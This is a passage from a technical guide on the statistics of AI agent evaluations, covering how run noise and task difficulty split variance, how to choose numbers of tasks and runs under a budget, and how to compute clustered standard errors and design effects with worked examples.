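The other half of the total variance, p(1 − p), is σ², so ρ is 0.5 whatever the success rate. More generally, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1) for any beta distribution, so ρ rises as a + b falls.

The same distribution can describe failures. At the running example's failure rate of 10%, it implies that the agent fails less than 1% of the time on about 62% of tasks and more than half the time on about 8%.

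Wang tested the fit by grouping models of similar accuracy and pooling their answers to each question. Pooling averages out differences in which questions each model tends to get right, so a single model's probabilities should vary at least as much across questions as the pooled ones.

Paired comparisons also suggest that 0.5 is closer to a lower limit for ρ than to a midpoint, which agrees with most of the direct measurements. When two models of similar accuracy answer the same question once each, the variance of the difference between their scores is usually close to p(1 − p). It would be 2p(1 − p) if the scores were independent. Covariance reduces the variance of a difference by twice its own size, so the covariance here must be about p(1 − p)/2. It comes entirely from questions that are hard or easy for both models. If both models have the same between-task variance τ², the covariance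 cannot exceed τ², so τ² must be at least about p(1 − p)/2.

The pattern doesn't hold when a model mostly guesses on a multiple-choice test, because its chance of success is about the same on every question and ρ is near zero. Wang also finds that very weak models tend to have similar success probabilities across questions, while better models have more questions with probabilities near 0 or 1. GPT-4o's ρ of 0.30 on the hardest GAIA questions, where it succeeded only 6.6% of the time, fits this tendency.

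Temperature also changes the split. In paired comparisons on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question noise was larger than run noise at temperature 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

### Why run noise dominates comparisons between similar agents

At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, Wang usually found more run noise than question noise in the difference between two models. This is compatible with a ρ of 0.5 or more, because ρ concerns a single agent's scores. Difficulty that the agents share adds to the variance of one agent's score, but it cancels when evaluators subtract one agent's score from another's on the same task.

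Suppose two agents have the same τ² and σ², and let r be the correlation between their success probabilities across tasks. With one run each, the variance of the difference on a task splits into two parts:

- between tasks: 2τ²(1 − r)
- between runs: 2σ²

The run part isn't reduced this way, because the two agents' random choices are independent. It is larger than the task part when r is above zero if ρ is 0.5, and when r is above two-thirds if ρ is 0.75. Wang suggests that current language models have highly correlated results because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

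On MATH500, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part, or less than a quarter in variance. For two models trained from the same starting model and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the question part was about one-sixth of the run part, or one thirty-sixth in variance. Averaging several runs per task can therefore make a comparison between closely related agents much more precise, even when it barely narrows either agent's own error bar.

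### Environment and infrastructure

An agent's score also depends on the machines that run it. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each task's container exactly the recommended memory and processing power and killed it if it used more. With no cap, the most generous setting, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%.

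Tripling the resource allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1%, but success did not change by more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources had made the test easier by letting agents use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

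Increasing the memory fivefold raised the SWE-bench score by 1.54 points, in a test of 227 problems with 10 attempts at each. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, possibly because of traffic on its servers, but has not measured the effect.

These experiments measured the effect of deliberately chosen settings, not the variance between randomly chosen environments. Getting even a rough variance from them requires an assumption about how setups differ in practice. Over the moderate range of settings, scores on Terminal-Bench differed by just under 2 points. If evaluators' setups spread scores evenly over that range, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 points, and if they spread scores evenly over the full 6 points, it would be about 1.7. Such an offset affects the whole suite, so it belongs in β².

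Environment faults can also look like differences in task difficulty. If a container always runs out of memory on one task, the agent fails that task every time, and the fault's effect is counted in τ². Terminal-Bench (2026) describes a revision of 28 tasks for version 2.1. Pass rates rose most on tasks where failures had been due to environment drift, unsuitable resource limits or faulty specifications, and some tasks that no agent had solved became solvable. Version 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set resource limits and allows eight hours for every task, so frontier models now rarely or never run out of time. An estimate of ρ from one version of a benchmark may therefore not hold for the next.

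Evidence on environments is still limited. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction but varied in size across several of its own models, and it did not rigorously test other companies' models. Sakib's estimate for tool-fault schedules comes from one small agent, and Tschisgale and Wulff's daily and weekly cycles come from one physics question. None of these studies measured variance across seeds, runs and days together for one agent on one suite, so evaluators have no typical value to use for ω² or β².

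### Other quantities called ρ

Some papers report a different kind of intraclass correlation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* ran 432 configurations of an agent five times each on four scientific tasks, varying such things as the model, the time limit and the instructions. It reports an intraclass correlation of 39.4%, or 46.1% when it counts only genuine attempts. These figures are the share of variance between *configurations*, calculated after subtracting each task's average, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Either figure could easily be mistaken for the ρ in the formula for a task-clustered error bar, but neither measures how similar runs on the same task are.

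*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses ρ for the share of variance in the *difference* between two methods that lies between tasks. This suits a comparison, but the value can be far below the ρ of either method alone, because subtracting the scores cancels the difficulty they share. On MATH500, for example, the share for differences is below 0.2 according to Wang's figures. Before using a published ρ, evaluators should check which groups the paper compared and whether it analysed scores or differences.

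### What a planner can assume

| Study | Tasks | Runs per task | ρ between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, average of 12 configurations | 500 | 10 | about 0.5 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | 26 to 86 per level | 64 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | 50 | 64 | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| Nguyen | 128 | 8 | about 0.65 |
| *cua-speedrun* | 50 | 5 | 0.83 and 0.93 |

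The values for Bjarnason and colleagues, Nguyen and *cua-speedrun* are calculations from their published results.

For an ordinary benchmark scored as success or failure, 0.5 is a reasonable starting value for ρ, and a planner should check that the design still works at 0.3 and 0.75. For a strong agent that nearly always gets the same result on the same task, 0.9 is more realistic. The running example has 40 tasks with 10 runs each. With a failure rate of 10%, and ignoring the families for now, the standard error for new tasks would be 2.9 points at a ρ of 0.3, 3.5 at 0.5 and 4.5 at 0.9. The standard error for the same 40 tasks would fall from 1.3 points at a ρ of 0.3 to 0.5 points at 0.9.

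If a 40-task suite had within-task variance similar to that of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, the standard deviation of a single pass from run noise would be about 3.5 times as large, or 2.5 to 6.4 points.

These studies do not report the variance between task families. Nguyen observes that tasks from the same code repository tend to succeed and fail together, but the figures above combine all differences between tasks, and Wang does not analyze clustering. Evaluators with grouped tasks need to estimate the variance between families from their own data.

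The ranges are least dependable for rare failures, such as an agent deleting a user's files once in a hundred runs. The measurements above are of task completion, mostly at success rates between about 15% and 90%, and a failure rate of 1% is compatible with any ρ from 0 to 1. Across 40 independent tasks with 10 runs each, the chance of seeing no failures is about 2% if the agent has a 1% chance of failing in every run, whatever the task, and 67% if it always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the others. Under the Beta(p, 1 − p) pattern, the chance is 31%.

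## Choosing how many tasks and how many runs

Evaluators can spend a budget on new tasks or on more runs of the tasks they already have. If the aim is a precise failure rate for new tasks, the formula τ²/M + σ²/(MN) shows what each option gains. In the running example, τ² and σ² are both 0.045. Treating the tasks as independent for now, the options compare as follows:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
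|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.4 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 2.6 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.5 points |

Doubling the 400 runs on the same 40 tasks narrows the error bar by a tenth of a point. Spreading the original 400 runs over 80 tasks narrows it by almost a full point, but requires building 40 more tasks.

### The limit on what reruns can gain

Rerunning tasks can remove at most a share 1 − ρ of the variance from one run per task. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, that share is two-thirds, and the variance with K answers per question is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its one-answer value. Four answers per question halve the variance, which is three-quarters of the possible reduction. Because the standard error is the square root of the variance, even unlimited answers would shorten the error bar by only 42%. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is 29%.

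In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit by running models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, the median ρ was 0.74. Unlimited reruns would shorten the error bar by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most run noise. The models wrote each program in a single attempt at a low temperature, so agents that work through many random steps may gain more from reruns.

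### The best number of runs for a budget

Suppose each new task costs c_t to build and check, and each run costs c_r. The total cost is then

C = M(c_t + N c_r)

The best number of runs per task follows in four steps:

1. The budget C pays for M = C/(c_t + N c_r) tasks.
2. With that many tasks, the variance of the score is (τ² + σ²/N)(c_t + N c_r)/C.
3. Multiplied out, this is [τ²c_t + σ²c_r + Nτ²c_r + σ²c_t/N]/C. Only the last two terms depend on N. Nτ²c_r grows with N because money spent on runs is not available for tasks, while σ²c_t/N shrinks.
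4. The product of those two terms is the same for every N, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting Nτ²c_r = σ²c_t/N gives

N = √( (σ²/τ²) × (c_t/c_r) )

The ratio σ²/τ² equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, so a planner needs only ρ and the cost ratio to choose N. If ρ is 0.5 and a task costs as much as 25 runs, N is √25 = 5. With the same costs, N is about 8 if ρ is 0.3 and about 3 if ρ is 0.75. Zhou and colleagues give this formula for language models, but it predates their work. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same formula for medical trials, with groups of patients instead of tasks and individual patients instead of runs.

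Missing the best N by a little costs almost nothing. At 25 runs per task built, the running example costs as much as 1,400 runs. The same budget could instead pay for these designs:

| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 51 | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 50 | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 46 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 40 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 31 | 3.9 points |

Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they decide how often to measure each patient. In an example from *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, each subject costs 60 and each measurement costs 10. The study costs 12,180 with one measurement per subject, 8,640 with three, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five.

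The cost ratio varies far more than ρ does. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task costs a median of $3.26 in model fees, ranging from $0.08 to $32. If a new task cost $400 to build and ρ were 0.5, the best number of runs would be 11 at the median price and 3 or 4 at the highest. Evaluators who will test several agents on the same tasks should divide c_t by the number of agents. With ten agents, a task that costs as much as 25 runs counts as only 2.5 runs, and one or two runs per agent are enough.

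When new tasks take no effort to create and precision is the only aim, one run per task is best. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for coding tasks that a program can rewrite into many equivalent variants. For a fixed total number of runs, the run term of the variance is the same however evaluators distribute the runs, so only using more variants improves precision. The result concerns precision about further variants of a task, and doesn't show that variants can replace different tasks. When a finished suite is too large for the budget, evaluators should likewise run a new task before they repeat an old one.

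### From a pilot to a number of tasks

Once N is fixed, the number of tasks follows from the standard error s that the evaluators want:

M = (τ² + σ²/N)/s²

A 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points needs a standard error of 2.55 points. With the running example's variances, that takes 83 tasks with five runs each, or 139 tasks with one run each. Seventy tasks would also be enough, but only with more than 80 runs each. With 69 tasks or fewer, no number of runs is enough. For the fixed-suite target, τ² drops out of the formula, and the existing 40 tasks with ten runs each already give an interval of about plus or minus 2 points.

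A pilot with at least two runs per task gives estimates of τ² and σ². Zhou and colleagues tested the accuracy of such estimates by calculating ρ from a random half of their problems and comparing it with the value from the other half. The average error was 0.10 to 0.11 with two runs per problem and 0.08 with all five, so most of the error came from having only about 50 problems in each half. An error of that size hardly affects the choice of N. If ρ is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the best N falls from 5 to 4.

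An error in the total variance is more serious, because the required number of tasks is proportional to that variance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends adding a margin to the calculated sample size, since a small or unrepresentative pilot can understate the variance. Without a pilot, evaluators have to assume both ρ and a failure rate p, which give τ² = ρp(1 − p) and σ² = (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). If they assume a 10% failure rate and the true rate is 20%, they will need 148 tasks instead of 83.

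### Other reasons to run a task again

One run per task may give the most precise score, but it does not show how much of the variance is run noise. Zhou and colleagues consider measuring that noise the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark.

Evaluators can estimate how noisy the runs are by repeating only some of the tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a suite of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact average over the planned runs, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they would. Their method runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then uses the number of disagreements to bound how far the unobserved runs could move the score. In a replay of recorded results from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the intervals were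 a median of 30.6% narrower than those from the same number of runs drawn at random from all the planned runs. The intervals cover the average over the planned runs on those 880 tasks, not performance on new tasks. The guarantee holds only if evaluators choose which tasks to repeat before they see any outcomes.

Reruns also show which tasks are unstable. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole lead came from a gain of 0.300 on one task. With three runs per configuration, both scored 0.800 on that task every time, and the lead shrank to 0.0035.

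Evaluators who know which tasks are unstable can give those tasks more runs. The best allocation for a fixed suite, called *Neyman allocation*, makes the number of runs on task i proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), the standard deviation of a single run, where pᵢ is the probability of success on that task. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities in a short pilot on every task and then distributes the remaining runs. On question-and-answer and coding benchmarks, this cut the variance by an average of 12.8% at eight runs per task and 33.6% at 64. The final score must be the average of the tasks' success rates, because pooling all runs would give the unstable tasks too much weight.

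The gain applies only to the fixed-suite target. In the running example, run noise is 9% of the variance for new tasks, so cutting that 9% by a third would shorten the error bar for new tasks by about 1.5%.

Some users also care whether an agent succeeds every time. *Pass^k* is the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The uniform and patchy agents both fail 10% of runs, but pass^5 is 59% for the uniform agent and 90% for the patchy one.

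For a task with c successes in N runs, Milletarì and Kundu estimate pass^k as the share of all sets of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, half of the sets of five qualify, so the estimate is 0.5. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.59, and this method overestimates pass^5 on average. The estimate requires at least k runs per task, so reporting pass^5 requires at least five, even if the cost formula gives a smaller N.

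### When extra tasks add little

The calculations so far treat every new task as an independent draw. Once the variance between the running example's eight families is included, the standard error is 5.2 points instead of 3.5, and the gain from 40 more tasks depends on where they come from:

| Design, with 400 runs in total | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 8 families of 5 tasks | 5.2 points |
| 8 families of 10 tasks | 4.9 points |
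| 16 families of 5 tasks | 3.8 points |

Even an unlimited number of tasks from the same eight families would leave a standard error of 4.3 points.

The cost formula also applies with families in place of tasks and tasks in place of runs. The best number of tasks per family is the square root of the product of two ratios: the variance within families over the variance between them, and the cost of starting a new family over the cost of adding a task to an existing one. In the running example, the variance ratio is 0.030/0.015, or 2, so five tasks per family is best if a new family costs about 12 times as much as another task in an existing one.

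A large suite can contain only a few families of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu analyse a benchmark with about 100 tasks in each of five business scenarios, such as retail and auto insurance. Before fine-tuning, their model's success rate ranged from 45.7% to 64.0% across the scenarios. Their published figures imply that the standard error of its overall average is about 1.5 percentage points when generalising to new tasks in the same five scenarios, but about 3.3 points when generalising to new scenarios. Adding tasks to the existing scenarios could reduce the larger figure only to about 2.9 points. These estimates are rough because there are only five scenarios, but they suggest that adding a sixth would reduce the larger error more than adding another hundred retail tasks.

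Reshuffling existing task families doesn't measure uncertainty about new ones either. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when tool-using agents should hold back from acting, repeatedly divides a fixed pool of families into different groups and warns against treating the spread between these divisions as a measure of that uncertainty.

Nor can extra tasks average out a shock that all tasks share, such as a slow server on the day of testing.

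### Testing on a selected subset

Evaluators can also save money by running only part of a suite. If they choose the subset at random, the usual standard error is still valid and reflects the smaller number of tasks. Many methods instead use earlier agents' results to choose especially informative tasks.

Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish agents. On seven agent benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, where one pass costs a median of $163, the smaller task set saved about $95 per agent. The rankings stayed close to those from the full suites, with an average rank correlation of about 0.95 for agents whose results weren't used to select the tasks.

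Task subsets predicted scores less reliably than rankings. Across the selection methods Ndzomga tested, the best predictions of full-suite scores explained 90% of the variance between agents when the method had data from all the other agents, but only 65% when the agent used a scaffold absent from that data. Ndzomga recommends reporting rankings instead of raw subset scores, and advises against using subsets to make claims about absolute capability.

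The usual standard error isn't valid here because the tasks weren't drawn at random. Suppose that eight of the running example's 40 tasks fall in the middle band and account for 32 of its 40 failures. Evaluating only those eight would give 32 failures in 80 runs, a failure rate of 40% instead of 10%. The standard error would measure how the score varies across tasks of middling difficulty, and adding more of them would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The filter also removes tasks that earlier agents nearly always passed, so the evaluation would miss a new agent's failures on them.

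In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) predict an agent's score on a full benchmark from as few as one task. A language model summarises each trace (the step-by-step record of what an agent did) under headings such as how the agent found the relevant code and whether it tested its fix. The method compares the new agent's summaries with those of agents whose full scores are known. It combines this comparison with an item-response model, which estimates task difficulty and agent ability from the agents' passes and failures.

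On SWE-bench Verified, one random task was enough for an average error below 10 percentage points, at an assumed cost of $2 per task. The item-response model alone needed five tasks, and the plain average of the new agent's results needed 20. But predicting the earlier agents' average score for every new agent, without running any tasks, already had an error of 13.9 points, so much of the accuracy comes from the earlier agents' data.

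The prediction error also shrinks more slowly than a standard error would as tasks are added. Going from one random task to 20 cut the error of the plain average from 44 points to 8, roughly as the square-root rule predicts, but cut the error of the trace comparison alone only from 8.1 to 6.0. Johnson and Helm describe the trace comparison as a high-bias, low-variance estimate, so an error bar based on its variance would leave out most of its error. They also tested choosing each task according to the agent's earlier results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the plain average of 20 tasks chosen this way was off by 13.2 points, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks.

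Predictions based on earlier agents' results are least reliable when the new agent is much better than those agents. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) built benchmark subsets using weaker language models and tested the subsets on the strongest 30% of models. All but one of the methods that relied on earlier results did worse than the average of a random sample.

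Evaluators can favour some questions over others and still get a valid confidence interval if they draw the questions at random and account for the selection when they calculate the interval. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) do this in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, using earlier results to decide which questions to favour. With large enough samples, their 95% intervals contain the model's score on the full benchmark about 95% of the time. The intervals can be as narrow as those from uniform random sampling while using as little as a fifth of the questions. They don't apply to the model's score on new tasks.

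## Computing a clustered standard error

A *clustered standard error* can be computed from just the scores and a list of which scores belong together, without the values for the variance components that the formulas so far need. Social scientists developed the method for data such as pupils grouped in schools, and it is now routine in economics. MacKinnon (2026) found in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that roughly half of the papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2021 to 2025 mentioned it.

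### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

1. Assign every run to a group, such as its task or its family.
2. Subtract the overall failure rate from every outcome, and add up these deviations within each group.
3. Square each group's sum, and add the squares across groups.
4. Divide by the square of the total number of runs, and take the square root.

The results below are invented to match the running example's variance components. Each task has ten runs.

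| Family | Failures on its five tasks | Total | Sum of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 20 | +15 |
| 2 | 7, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 12 | +7 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | +1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −4 |
| 6, 7 and 8 (each) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −5 |

At a failure rate of 10%, a family's 50 runs would contain 5 failures on average, so the sum of its deviations is its number of failures minus 5. The squares of the eight sums add up to 382. Dividing by 400² gives a variance of 0.0024 and a standard error of 4.9 points.

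This is slightly too small, because the deviations are from the observed failure rate instead of the true one. The usual correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of groups. With eight families, it raises the standard error to 5.2 points. The same steps work at every level:

| Groups | Number of groups | Sum of squares | Standard error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs (naive) | 400 | 36 | 1.5 points |
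| Tasks | 40 | 192 | 3.5 points |
| Families | 8 | 382 | 5.2 points |

### Miller's formula

Miller writes the clustered standard error as the naive one plus an adjustment:

SE_clustered = √( SE²_naive + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here n is the number of scores, s̄ is their average, and s_ic is score i in group c. For every pair of different scores in the same group, the triple sum adds the product of their deviations from s̄. The product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average. With families as groups, the squared deviations of single outcomes contribute 36 to the total of 382, and the pairs contribute 346. Squaring the sum of a group's deviations gives both parts, just as (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

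The formula follows from the covariance grid, whose entries add up to n² times the variance of the average. Evaluators don't know the true covariances, so they estimate each one with the product of two deviations. A single product is a poor estimate, but the errors average out over many groups. The sum leaves out pairs from different groups because their covariance is assumed to be zero. Including every pair would always give a standard error of zero, because the deviations in the whole dataset add up to zero.

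MacKinnon calls the assumption of no correlation between groups crucial, because without it the method fails however much data there is. Results within a group can be correlated in any way, and the pattern can differ between groups, so the agent can be consistent in one task family and erratic in another.

Miller describes the result as a "sliding scale" between two extremes. If scores within a group are uncorrelated, as with the uniform agent, the positive and negative products cancel on average and only the naive standard error remains. If they are perfectly correlated, as with the patchy agent, each group acts as a single observation. The patchy agent's task sums are +9 for the four tasks it always fails and −1 for the other 36. Their squares add up to 360, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points, the same as for 40 independent runs.

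### Averaging each task first

When every task has the same number of runs, there is a shortcut. The deviations on task i add up to N(ȳᵢ − ȳ), where ȳᵢ is the task's failure rate and ȳ the overall rate. Before the correction, the clustered variance is therefore

Σᵢ N²(ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (MN)² = Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / M²

The textbook variance for an average of M numbers, applied to the task rates, is Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (M(M − 1)). The standard error it gives is larger than the clustered one by a factor of √(M/(M − 1)), or 1.3% with 40 tasks, and the G/(G − 1) correction removes this difference. Evaluators can therefore average the runs on each task and treat the 40 averages as the data. If all families have the same number of tasks, they can average again and treat the eight family rates as the data. Milletarì and Kundu likewise repeat the averaging for scenarios, the top level of their data.

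*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) follows this procedure, averaging three runs of each task before it computes a standard error over 93 or 100 tasks. The paper's reason is that pooling the runs would confuse differences in task difficulty with noise between runs.

None of this applies to the fixed-suite target, for which the standard error is √(σ̂²/(MN)), or 1.1 points for the results above. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* reports both kinds of standard error, with errors clustered by task for pass rates and costs, and separate "rerun" errors for how far its benchmark score would move if the same evaluation were run again.

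### The design effect

Suppose there are M groups of N scores, each score has variance v, and any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of a group's sum then contains N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of ρv. Adding up the M groups and dividing by (MN)² gives

Var = (v/(MN)) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the naive variance. The second is the *design effect*, which measures how much grouping inflates that variance. For the running example grouped by task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. This multiplies the standard error by √5.5, or about 2.35, raising it from 1.5 to 3.5 points.

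Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. The 400 runs provide roughly as much information about new tasks as 73 independent runs would, before accounting for correlation between tasks in the same family. Each run shares its family with 49 others. Nine of these are on the same task, with a correlation of 0.5, and 40 are on other tasks, with a correlation of 0.015/0.09, or one-sixth. Including the family correlation raises the design effect to 1 + 9 × 0.5 + 40/6 = 12.2 and lowers the effective sample size to 33.

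As N grows, the effective number of runs per task approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand runs of a task count for slightly less than two independent runs. The same limit applies when a language model grades the same answer repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

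A small ρ can still matter if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of safety-test prompts in groups of 25 with a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

A small ρ can also change whether a borderline result is significant. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of memory that agents write for themselves, has 360 runs on 36 facts, ten per fact, with a ρ of 0.077. One difference between two kinds of run was 1.99 naive standard errors from zero, just enough for significance at the 5% level. The design effect of 1.69 makes the standard error 1.3 times as large, and the 95% interval then includes zero.

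The design effect is most useful for planning an evaluation, or for judging a published result when the individual scores are unavailable. When the scores are available, the clustered formula is better because it doesn't assume that every pair of scores in a group is equally correlated.

### Groups of unequal size

Unequal numbers of runs can change the failure rate itself. Suppose evaluators run the first task in the table another 20 times to investigate it, and the agent fails every time. Pooling all runs now gives 60 failures in 420, or 14.3%, although the agent is no worse. The average of the 40 task rates is still 10%. Evaluators should normally give every task the same weight, however often they ran it.

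When task families differ in size, evaluators have to choose whether to weight every task equally or every family equally. The two choices give different average success rates if large families are easier or harder than small ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, simulated small evaluations from the results of 129 agents and other systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. When the simulation picked repositories with equal probability and then took the same number of tasks from each, the average success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points below the rate on all 500 tasks.

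Any weights wᵢ that add up to 1 fit into the clustered formula:

SE = √( G/(G − 1) × Σ_g [ Σ_(i in g) wᵢ(ȳᵢ − ȳ_w) ]² )

The inner sum runs over the tasks in group g, and ȳ_w is the weighted average. Setting every wᵢ to 1/M weights the tasks equally.

Unequal group sizes also reduce precision. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect of 1 + [(CV² + 1)n̄ − 1]ρ, where n̄ is the average group size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. If half of the 40 tasks had 15 runs and half had 5, CV would be 0.5 and the design effect would rise from 5.5 to 6.75. The pooled failure rate would then have a standard error of 3.9 points instead of 3.5. An average that weights tasks equally would have a standard error of 3.6 points, so equal weighting is also more precise here.

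A third option is to weight groups by how precisely each one is measured. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* reports that these minimum-variance weights needed the smallest sample in a comparison for medical trials. But they can shift the estimate if the precisely measured groups are also unusually easy or hard.

One very large group makes inferences much less reliable than one very small group does. MacKinnon considers 19 groups of 500 observations and a twentieth group of either 10 or 10,000. With only 10 observations in the twentieth group, the data behave almost like 19 equal groups. If it has 10,000, it contains more than half of the data, and inferences are likely to be very unreliable whatever the method. Weighting all groups equally might help when the twentieth group is large, but when it is small, its 10 observations would have as much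 influence as the 500 in each other group.

### Which level to cluster at

Evaluators should cluster at the highest level that they sampled as a unit and within which results are correlated. Anthropic describes the first condition as clustering "on the unit of randomization". If a suite's designers chose eight codebases and then wrote five tasks for each, the unit of randomization is the codebase.

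Clustering by family already includes every pair of runs on the same task, so clustering by task as well is unnecessary. Clustering only by task, however, leaves out pairs of runs on different tasks in the same family. In the running example, this gives 3.5 points instead of 5.2, an error bar one-third too short. The mistake is easy to overlook because the evaluators have clustered, and their error bar is already more than twice the naive one.

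Sometimes an evaluation includes every family of interest rather than a sample of them. For example, a company may only want to know how its agent does on the eight kinds of request it handles. Differences between the eight families then add no uncertainty to the average, and the only uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks within them and from the runs. Evaluators can compare each task with its own family's average instead of the overall average, which gives a standard error of about 3.0 points for the results above.

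Qiu shows why a high correlation alone does not justify clustering. The problems in MATH-500 fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, with a ρ of 0.40. When each simulated test drew all its problems from 12 of these combinations, scores varied 2.87 times as much as when the mix was fixed, close to the design effect's prediction of 3.14. When every test had the same mix, intervals computed without clustering contained the true score 99% of the time.

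The second condition, correlated results, also needs checking. GSM-Symbolic generates variants of school mathematics questions from templates, and Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 between variants of the same template. A test of 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, while one with ten variants from each of ten templates had 9.2. On SWE-bench Verified, the median ρ within a repository was only 0.034. Forty randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Over the whole suite, however, even a ρ of 0.034 would give a design effect of 2.4 if the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the 12 repositories. The actual effect is larger because the repositories vary widely in size.

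When the right level of clustering is unclear, choosing too low or too high a level carries a risk. *Testing for the Appropriate Level of Clustering in Linear Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) cites simulations in which tests that ignored clustering found a nonexistent effect more than 50% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Clustering at too high a level leaves few groups and a noisy standard error.

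They propose a test that compares the sums of squares at the two levels. For the results above, the corrected sums are 437 by family and 197 by task, a difference of 240. That is about 2.2 times the difference's estimated standard deviation, which suggests that results within families are correlated. The test is rough with only eight families, and MacKinnon recommends using it as a diagnostic, not to choose the clustering level. If designers built the tasks in families, a non-significant result is weak grounds for ignoring the families.

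### Groupings that cross

Tasks sit inside families, but a shared environment can cut across all of them. If every task runs on each of ten days, two runs may be correlated because they belong to the same family or because they happened on the same day. *Two-way clustering* counts both kinds of pair:

Var = Var(by family) + Var(by day) − Var(by family and day)

The last term treats each combination of family and day as a group. It is subtracted because the first two terms both include the pairs of observations within these groups.

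Suppose the 400 runs in the table were spread over ten days, with one run of each task per day. A slow server contributed to 12 failures on the first day, and each of the other days had 2 to 4. In one arrangement of failures that fits these totals, the standard error is 5.2 points when clustered by family, 2.3 by day and 1.9 by combination of family and day. The two-way standard error is √(5.2² + 2.3² − 1.9²), or 5.4 points. Clustering only by combination gives too small an error because it leaves out the correlations between runs that share only a family or only a day.

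The subtraction can make the estimate too small or even negative. MacKinnon notes that in large samples a two-way standard error cannot be smaller than either one-way version, so a smaller one is probably due to chance. The remedy he describes is to compute all three standard errors and use the largest. Both groupings also need a reasonable number of groups.

If the whole suite ran on one day, two-way clustering can't capture the effect of the day. All the scores fall in one day group, where their deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the day's estimated contribution is zero however much it changed the score. An environment that belongs to a single task needs no second grouping, since clustering by task or family already covers it.

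### How much clustering has changed error bars

The first three rows below show Miller's 2024 comparison of clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. Newer results cover repeated runs, including agent runs.

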